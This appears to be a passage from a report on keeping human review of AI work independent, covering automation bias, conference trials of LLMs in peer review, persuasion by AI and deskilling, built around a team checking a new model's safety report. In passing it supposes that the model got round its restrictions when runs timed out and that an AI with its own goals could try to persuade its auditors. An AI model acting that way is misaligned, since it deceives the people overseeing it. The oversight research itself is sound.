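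The other experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% correct to 24.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists also did worse. All 27 radiologists worked with the suggestions, so the study shows how much harm wrong advice can do, but not whether writing down a rating first would have prevented it.

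In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without it. For each scenario, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. GPT-4 drafted the advice, and Yan edited it so that half was right and half misleading.

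When the AI's advice was misleading, people who judged before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, about as often as people without AI. People who saw the advice first did worse, at 37.3%. When the advice was right, people who judged first scored 65.2% and the others 66.2%. That difference was not significant, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from judging first. Judging first reduced the AI's influence but did not remove it. People who did so still switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of cases with good advice, and from right to wrong in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice.

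Everett and colleagues found no such benefit. Their 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The two studies probably conflict because the quality of the AI's advice differed. Yan made half of the advice wrong, while the AI in the clinical trial scored at least as well alone as the clinicians did with its help, so they had little to gain from resisting its advice. An oversight team needs protection when the AI is wrong, and the team cannot tell in advance when that will be.

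Other results are less favourable. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people an AI's suggestion immediately with asking them to decide first. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, reports that deciding first unexpectedly increased overreliance among the 300 participants. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. A possible explanation is that a quick first guess takes little effort and gives people little reason to defend it.

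On this evidence, asking for a first answer is not enough. In the AI-off critique, the reviewer also has to examine raw evidence and write down an objection, which these experiments did not require, but nobody has shown that this makes pre-commitment reliable. Even if it doesn't improve accuracy, a locked judgement gives the team the initial estimate it needs to calculate the weight of advice.

### Choosing the critic

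A team can follow every step and still get objections that nobody believes. Teams often force disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever they personally think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). People who heard a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions to a problem than people who heard someone playing the role. The experiment studied discussion, but the result plausibly applies to written reviews of test data too. A critic who is playing a role can stop at the first respectable objection, and colleagues who know the critic doesn't mean it have less reason to answer.

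The coordinator could therefore ask possible reviewers in private, before they read the draft, how likely they think it is that the new model respected its restrictions. Someone with real doubts is a better choice than someone who has agreed to sound doubtful. If nobody has doubts, the team should not ask anyone to pretend, but it can ask the reviewer to name the evidence that would change their mind and then look for it.

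Experience also helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. This is weak evidence because there were so few readers, and wrong suggestions did affect the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study.

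Temperament may also matter. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, when the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups got better at identifying the right ingredient, so the difference is a reason to choose critics carefully but not a reason to exempt anyone.

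### Where critiques belong in a long project

A single critique at the end comes too late to fix a badly designed test cheaply. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, worked out when a person should review an AI agent's work if they can only do so a few times. Suppose the agent works through T stages and the person reviews K times. Let d₀ be the number of stages before the first review, d₁ the number between the first and second, and so on, with d_K stages left after the last. In the simplest version of the model, the best schedule minimises:

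Σ [κ·d_j(d_j + 1)/2 + η(K − j)·d_j] + d_K(d_K + 1)/2, summing over j = 0 to K − 1

Here κ is the share of error that remains after a review, and η is the effort of reading one stage's work relative to the error that an extra stage without review adds. Error grows more than proportionally with the gap between reviews, which favours equal gaps. But each review covers everything produced so far, so later reviews take more effort, which favours reviewing early and then leaving longer gaps. With ten stages, three reviews and κ = 0.5, the best times are after stages 3, 6 and 9 if reading takes no effort, and after stages 1, 4 and 8 if η = 0.6.

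Luo and Ding's experiments give stronger evidence for holding reviews than for any particular schedule. On a web design task, work reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74 out of 10 for quality. Work with evenly spaced reviews scored 7.56, with late reviews 6.58, and with no review 4.36. On a writing task, every schedule with three reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06, against 3.93 without any. The experiments used language models in place of human reviewers, so the results cannot reflect tiredness or automation bias.

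The model also relies on a reviewer who knows what the finished work should look like and steers the agent towards it. Critiquing a safety report is a different job, and a critic who has steered the work from the start is partly judging their own decisions. The team can still review early, as long as someone new does the final critique.

A sensible schedule for the safety report has three critiques: one of the test criteria and script before the tests run, one of a sample of raw logs before anyone calculates the pass rate, and one of the finished report. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) uses similar timing in AI-assisted social science, where researchers approve each choice of method before they can see the resulting estimates. The study did not observe how people behaved at these checkpoints, but the reasoning is sound, because a team that decides how to count a time-out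 before seeing the results cannot choose the rule that gives the better pass rate.

### When the procedure breaks down

The reviewer may already have seen the AI's summaries, perhaps in a meeting or a project update. A judgement locked after that already reflects the AI's influence. The coordinator should ask what the reviewer has seen before assigning the work, and give any claims the summaries covered to someone who hasn't seen them. If everyone in a small team has seen them, the only independent reader may be someone from another team. If no such person is available, the reviewer should note in the critique what they had read.

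A critique without AI is harder when the material is itself AI-written, as the safety report and its script are. The reviewer has to read both but can choose the order. They start with the test criteria and the logs, label the 60 sampled runs by hand as pass, fail or unclear, and only then compare their labels with the script's. If the script counts a timed-out run as a pass, the labels will differ. The reviewer reads the report last, when they already know roughly what it should say. The transcripts need care because they contain the new model's own account of what it was doing. The reviewer should judge the commands it ran and treat its explanations as claims to check.

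Lack of time weakens a critique even when the rest of the procedure is in place. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced pathologists' answers more when they worked under time pressure. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to make it harder to finish the task. A team that allows one afternoon for the whole report will probably only skim it. It would do better to spend the afternoon on the pass rate alone and record that nobody has critiqued the rest.

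Using the procedure too often also weakens it. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing methods made automation bias worse in some research, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A reviewer who has to lock a judgement on every minor edit will soon write "no concerns" out of habit, and will do the same when reviewing the pass rate.

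## Trials of review with and without AI

In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML ran the largest test so far of a ban on AI in review. It randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to the ban or to a rule that allowed limited help from AI. The experiment measured scores, decisions and how others rated the reviews, but not how many faults reviewers found. A team deciding how far to trust AI in review therefore also needs evidence from medicine, studies of AI-written critiques and research on persuasion.

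### Two rules at one conference

ICML banned language models in reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers asked 500 past reviewers about a full ban, and 74 replied. About 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban when acting as reviewers, while about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some AI. About half said that, as authors, they would insist on reviewers who used no AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that they adopted two rules because any single rule would have alienated much of the community.

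Policy A bans language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search or spelling checkers. Policy B lets reviewers give the paper to a model that doesn't train on their data and ask it to explain concepts, look for related work and polish the finished review. They may not ask it to summarise the paper, name strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.

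ICML's example workflow for Policy B resembles pre-commitment. The reviewer reads the paper with the model's help, then writes the summary, strengths and weaknesses, and overall judgement without it. The reviewer uses the model again only to improve the wording. This judgement is less independent than one in an AI-off critique, because the reviewer has already seen the model's explanation of the paper.

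Authors said whether they required Policy A or would allow Policy B, and reviewers stated their preference. Authors required Policy A for 29.4% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% wanted Policy A, 33.9% wanted Policy B and 49.9% would accept either. Anyone who required Policy A for their own paper had to be willing to review under it. Papers that required Policy A went only to reviewers under that policy, while the other papers could have reviewers from both groups. Each reviewer followed the same policy for every paper they reviewed.

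### What the randomised comparison found

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report two randomisations. In the first, the organisers moved a random 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B over to Policy A. In the second, they randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed Policy B, putting 1,008 under Policy A and 912 under Policy B. The researchers then compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, which they could do for 940 papers.

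Area chairs, who manage a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, rated the quality of the reviews. The researchers adjusted these ratings for chairs who were generally harsh or generous.

| Outcome | Papers moved to Policy A | Papers kept under Policy B | Same paper: Policy B reviewers minus Policy A reviewers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
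| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews of papers under Policy B were 250 characters longer (95% interval 204 to 296), and chairs rated these reviews 0.08 points higher (0.05 to 0.12). Adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. When reviewers from the two groups assessed the same paper, chairs rated their reviews about equally.

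These figures describe the effect of being assigned a policy, which is smaller than the effect of using AI if many reviewers ignore the policy. If the policy changes whether a share d of reviewers use AI, and using it moves a score by x points, the measured difference will be about d·x. In a survey after the review process ended, 91.5% of reviewers under Policy B and 22.5% under Policy A said they had used a model, which gives d = 0.69. On that figure, using AI could have moved the average score by at most about 0.1 points in either direction.

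Results from the text detector Pangram suggest a smaller change in behaviour. It classed 48.2% of reviews from the randomised Policy A group as human-written, against 35.4% from the Policy B group. That difference gives d = 0.13, at which the trial's results would be compatible with an effect of about half a point. Neither the survey nor the detector gives a good estimate of d, because the survey covered only people who chose to answer it and the detector misses reviewers who ask a model questions but write the text themselves. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on average scores only if the survey answers are roughly right.

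A better estimate of d would not settle the main question. Two groups can have the same average score and miss different faults, and a chair may rate a fluent review highly without knowing what it missed. Policy B also prohibited asking an AI what is wrong with the work, which is the use that matters most to an oversight team. The trial does suggest that people can give up AI help with reading and wording without others thinking less of their reviews. Reviewing would probably take them longer, as 76.3% of the reviewers who used a model said it had saved them time.

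### Reviewers who broke the rules

The survey had 1,486 respondents, most of them reviewers. Under Policy A, 22.5% of reviewers reported using a model despite the ban. Under Policy B, 36.5% reported at least one disallowed use. They had asked a model for feedback, questions or edge cases (24.2%), had it draft an outline or part of the review (16.2%), or asked it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Asking a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention, was more common than any of these (40.7%).

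The true rates could be higher, because the survey left out people the organisers had already caught and over-represented highly rated reviewers. Respondents who thought their use might have been inappropriate often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about where the limit was. One said the model had sometimes influenced their final judgement.

The organisers also looked for violations directly. They marked the files of submitted papers so that a review copied from a language model would probably contain a recognisable trace, and a person checked every match. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. The other 108 had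 no active paper under that arrangement. The organisers also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the trace.

The method was designed to avoid false accusations. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000, but acknowledged that the method was easy to evade and might catch only careless copying. It flagged about 1.5% of reviews under Policy A, far below the share of reviewers who later admitted to using a model.

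*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post about the episode, calls the exercise absurd. It argues that conference reviewing has become so burdensome and so bad at judging papers that people will naturally hand the work to a model, and that next year they will check for the marks first. The survey answers about workload support part of this criticism.

A company can enforce a ban on AI more easily than a conference whose 17,000 volunteers use their own laptops. It can give the reviewer of the safety report a computer without AI tools for two days. But if it bans AI without extending the deadline, its reviewers will have the same reason to cheat that the ICML reviewers described. The results also favour a simple rule over a detailed one. Under Policy B, a reviewer who asked a model to explain a result could easily go on to ask whether the result was right, and many did.

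### The experiment at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is testing the use that ICML's Policy B left out. In its 2026 experiment, reviewers who consent are randomly assigned a condition for each paper, provided the paper's authors have consented too. NeurIPS describes three conditions:

- The reviewer works without assistance.
- The reviewer can use a language model inside the reviewing website, with minimal guidance.
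- The reviewer can use the same kind of model with more structured guidance on how to interact with it.

Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. Because a reviewer's condition can change from paper to paper, researchers should be able to compare the same person's reviews with and without AI help. The website also logs reviewers' prompts and the model's responses, whereas the ICML researchers had to rely largely on people's own accounts.

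The experiment was still under way when Kim, Deng and colleagues described it in September 2026. Its results will show how structured guidance changes reviews, but they will again depend on chairs' opinions of quality. A reviewer in the unassisted condition can also open another chatbot in a different window.

### Where AI help improves a review

Human reviewers working without AI miss many flaws. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify some flaws. Banning AI from review entirely would mean missing any flaws that a model can find but people don't.

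*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when an AI-written critique pointed some out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested a model trained to criticise code. The model caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that were not there. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

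In a newer study, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions that were too hard for most of them. The table shows their results with Qwen2.5-72B, the larger of the study's two models.

| | Hard maths questions | Advanced English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Model alone | 63.3% | 65.6% |
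| Person who compared two of the model's answers | 68.8% | 67.2% |

People who could not answer the questions themselves did much better when they judged the model's answers, and slightly outperformed the model. On the maths questions, adding the model's critiques of its own answers raised accuracy to 70.3%, but another layer of critique lowered it to 65.6%. These questions each had one correct option, which the model often found, whereas someone reviewing a safety report has no list of possible faults that includes the right one.

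A randomised study at ICLR 2025 tested an arrangement closer to what an oversight team needs, in which reviewers wrote their reviews before an AI commented on them. As Kim, Deng and colleagues summarise it, 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which were which found them more informative.

#### The mammography trial

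The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, an AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

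*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening was therefore no worse by the trial's standard, but the trial did not show that it prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

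Radiologists also had 44% less to read, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. It reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

MASAI is a counterexample to the idea that people should always judge first, because its radiologists could see the AI's marks and the programme still found more cancers. But the AI did one narrow task, and later diagnoses showed what the screening had missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes this kind of task, flagging findings in an image, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician has to assemble scattered information into a diagnosis. Reviewing a safety report is closer to open-ended reasoning, and nobody has tens of thousands of earlier deployments with known outcomes to test the evaluation aid against.

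Another mammography study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human readings independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. An oversight team can copy it by letting the evaluation aid raise concerns that people must discuss, but not close concerns that a person has raised.

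#### When adding a person makes things worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

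This finding is a reason not to assume that adding a human sign-off makes an AI review safer. It also means that a team needs to know how well its reviewers do alone on each kind of fault, because the same reviewer could improve the AI's work on one kind and worsen it on another.

### The argument for deferring to reliable AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the term AI preemptionism for the strongest form of deference to AI, the view that a reliable AI's output should replace a person's own reasons for a belief. On this view, a reviewer who is right less often than the AI should adopt its answer rather than weigh it against their own, because someone who mixes a less reliable view with a more reliable one will usually be less accurate than someone who adopts the more reliable one.

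Suppose an AI and a human reviewer each read transcripts to judge whether a new model tried to get round a restriction. The AI is right about 95% of the time, the reviewer is right about 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of transcripts, and the AI will be right in 83% of those disagreements. If the reviewer overrules the AI whenever they disagree, the team's accuracy will fall from 95% to 80%.

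But the disagreements, which cover 23% of the transcripts, also contain four fifths of the AI's mistakes. If the team looks at those transcripts again, it has a chance to correct most of the AI's mistakes, even though the reviewer is much less accurate than the AI. If the reviewer defers from the start, there will be no disagreements to look at. Deferring can therefore be a poor way to find out whether the AI has failed, even when it is the right way to settle a question. A second look at disagreements helps less when the reviewer and the AI make the same errors, as the joint-failure formula shows.

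Lange rejects preemptionism, for reasons that also apply to oversight. An AI's successes can make it look infallible, it may give no sign of doubt when it is wrong, and a person who has given up their own reasons has nothing to fall back on if the AI offers none. Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

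- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A person or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

At least two of these could apply to the safety report. The evaluation aid's track record comes from older models, and the new model may behave in ways the aid has never assessed. A reviewer who saw the new model working around a restriction when a run timed out also has evidence that the aid may not have taken into account.

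The weak point is that somebody has to notice these situations. Lange expects that people who know they may need to withdraw their deference will stay engaged and keep their skills. But research on automation bias shows that people often stop checking suggestions even when they have full power to reject them. Lange also thinks that few current AI systems meet the conditions for default deference, which include sustained accuracy in their field and a way for users to detect when an exception applies. An oversight team can use deference to settle routine questions, but only if it assigns someone to look at the evidence first.

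### Faults that unaided people can still find

The case for independent human review depends on reviewers being able to find problems. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that they can. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers that well-paid experts had reviewed in detail through a Harvard service. The AI's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews, and no invented sources.

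Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that an AI judge from another company preferred the AI's review in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time. The AI's reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas compared, including theory and framing.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one of 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Their own study compared reviews as advice. It did not measure whether authors produced better papers afterwards, or how many planted faults each reviewer caught. The lack of a fault-detection test matters for oversight teams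 because a thorough, accurate and helpful review can still miss a fault that should stop a deployment.

Even so, an oversight team should take the result seriously and not assume that people are better at everything that seems to need judgement. Whether they are better depends on the kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example in the safety report | What finding it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The script counts timed-out runs as passes. | Reading the code and checking it against the logs |
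| Evidence | The report says the model respects its restrictions, but the team tested only some of them. | Comparing each claim with what the team actually tested |
| Framing | The report gives an average pass rate, although a single serious attempt to evade a restriction might matter more. | Asking whether the report measures the right thing |
| Purpose | The tests used tasks of a few minutes, and the company plans to let the model run unattended for days. | Knowing what the company will use the model for |

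AI tools will probably take over most of the search for faults of calculation. They can read the whole script and every log entry, and a person can confirm what they find by running a corrected version. How well this works still depends on the tool, since the team's own evaluation aid missed the time-out fault. For faults of evidence, an AI can list the tests behind each claim, and a person can check the list.

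Faults of framing and purpose are harder to delegate to AI, although no trial shows that people find them more reliably than AI does. An AI reviewer works from the material it is given, which may not include the company's deployment plans or its promises to customers. Its errors on these points are also hard to detect, because no script can check whether the report addresses the right question. King and Worthington themselves are concerned, according to Times Higher Education, that AI tends towards conventional ideas and could make science more uniform. If the AI tools used to draft and evaluate a safety report applied the same conventional standard, both would accept an average pass rate.

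The company is also accountable for its decision about how much risk to accept. A reviewer can use an AI to collect the considerations, but a reviewer who has only approved the AI's reasoning will struggle to defend the decision later.

### Why an AI's argument is not neutral input

A team could try to get the benefits of both by letting reviewers discuss the evidence with an AI and then make up their own minds. This assumes that people can weigh an AI's arguments on their merits, which *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

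In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. The debaters did not improve significantly after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, an AI was better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give more to charity.

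The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether they felt their partner had made things up (0.05).

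An evaluation aid is usually not instructed to persuade. Reviewers can also check what it tells them against the logs, and they have more reason to do so than the participants did. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The effect faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, but that is too slow to help much when a team has to decide within days.

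The finding about volume matters most for a safety report. An evaluation aid that replies to one objection with 15 fluent reasons why the time-outs are harmless may well convince the reviewer, whether or not the reasons are true. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the more serious possibility that an AI with its own goals could try to persuade the people who audit it.

The team can limit the risk by controlling the form of the AI's review. It can ask for a short numbered list in which every item cites a log entry or a line of the script, with no general conclusion about whether the model is safe. Reviewers should check the items one at a time and not argue with the AI in a chat window. If they need an explanation, they can ask a colleague who has read the logs.

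### How much review to keep AI-free

A rule for AI-free review has to weigh what the review could prevent against the time it takes. Let p be the chance that a claim contains a serious fault, b the chance that the AI review misses it, and h the chance that an unaided reviewer finds a fault that the AI has missed. If L is the cost of letting the fault through and c is the cost of the critique, an AI-free critique is worth doing when:

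p·b·h·L > c

Suppose p is 5%, b is 20% and h is 50%. A critique that takes two working days is then worthwhile if a missed fault would cause a loss equivalent to more than 400 working days. If h is only 10%, the threshold rises to 2,000 days. The loss from an incident that forces the company to withdraw a model could easily exceed both figures, while the loss from a formatting mistake in the report would be far below them.

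The team can estimate h from reviewers' unaided hit rate, the share of planted faults they find without AI. It should measure this separately for each kind of fault and include faults its evaluation aid tends to miss, because a reviewer who finds only the faults the aid also finds adds very little, even with a good hit rate.

The rule below turns this into four cases. No trial has tested the rule, and its cutoff of one half is a judgement that a team should adjust.

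| | Reviewer finds at least half of planted faults unaided | Reviewer finds fewer than half |
|---|---|---|
| **A missed fault could change the decision to deploy** | A person critiques the whole claim without AI before anyone opens an AI review. | A person examines the framing, the purpose and a sample of raw evidence without AI. An AI then searches the rest, and a person checks each finding. The team also brings in a stronger reviewer. |
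| **The team could correct a missed fault cheaply later** | A person critiques a random sample without AI, perhaps one claim in ten. | The AI reviews first and a person checks its findings. AI-free work here serves mainly as practice. |

In the top right case, the team should not describe the claim as independently reviewed until a reviewer with a better hit rate has examined it. If the team can't find one, the people who decide on deployment need to know that the claim rests on an AI's review. They may prefer to delay deployment or release the model to fewer users.

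People should also decide, before the results come in, which claims are high-stakes. In MASAI, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram. That was reasonable for an AI whose performance had been measured, but an evaluation aid that misses the problem with the time-outs would rate the safety report as low-risk and send it to fewer readers.

Suppose the team's reviewers find six out of ten planted faults in transcripts, but only two out of ten in analysis scripts. They should read the sampled transcripts without AI and record whether they think the new model respected its restrictions. For the script, they should use an AI evaluation aid to search for errors, confirm each one against the logs, and ask an engineer from another team to read the part that calculates the pass rate.

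## Keeping skills through regular work without AI

Reviewers who find only two in ten planted faults in analysis scripts will not get better if AI checks every script for them, so they need practice with AI off. Practice should go to whoever needs it most, and it can use an old report whose faults the team already knows. An AI-off critique, by contrast, protects one decision, such as whether to accept the pass rate in the safety report. It should go to the best reviewer available, because giving a crucial pass rate to the team's weakest script reader for practice puts the deployment decision at risk.

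Most research in this area measures how using AI harms people's skills, and very little tests programmes to prevent this. The research covers two separate problems. Experts can lose skills they had, and learners can fail to acquire them.

### Do experts lose skills they had?

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and the clinics switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced AI with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

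Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the study, which freed the clinics to see other patients, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results were partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The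 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

If the fall was real, regular work without AI may not be enough to maintain skills. After the doctors started using AI, they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and that did not keep their detection rate up. One possible reason is that doctors seldom learn about the adenomas they miss, so unaided work gives them little feedback.

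In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI. This was higher than the 22.4% they found without AI after it was introduced, but no better than the 28.4% they had found before. An oversight team should measure how well its reviewers work alone before it introduces an evaluation aid. Otherwise it may mistake a decline in their unaided work for a benefit of the tool.

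A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm across 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

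Only the less experienced doctors did significantly better with AI. Once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the AI's help had not led to measurable learning. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain after the AI was removed almost disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors.

This only partly rebuts the Polish result. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary, but they did not measure unaided work during the AI period, so they cannot tell whether performance dipped and recovered or never dipped. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is still consistent with a lasting fall of about 5 percentage points.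 Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall after AI arrived, although ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss.

If a drop in performance goes away once the AI is gone, the cause is probably a lapse of attention more than a lost skill. Doctors who are used to a machine marking polyps may search less actively on days when it is off. The same could happen to a reviewer who uses an evaluation aid all week and does a critique without it on Friday. A few days without AI beforehand might help, but nobody has tested this.

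### People who never learn the skill

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers have run randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

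In Anthropic's own account of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer would need to find the fault in the time-out script. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

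More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group working without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced members of an oversight team also have to learn something new whenever the developer changes its log format or test software, so a rule about learning without AI should not apply only to new recruits.

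Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
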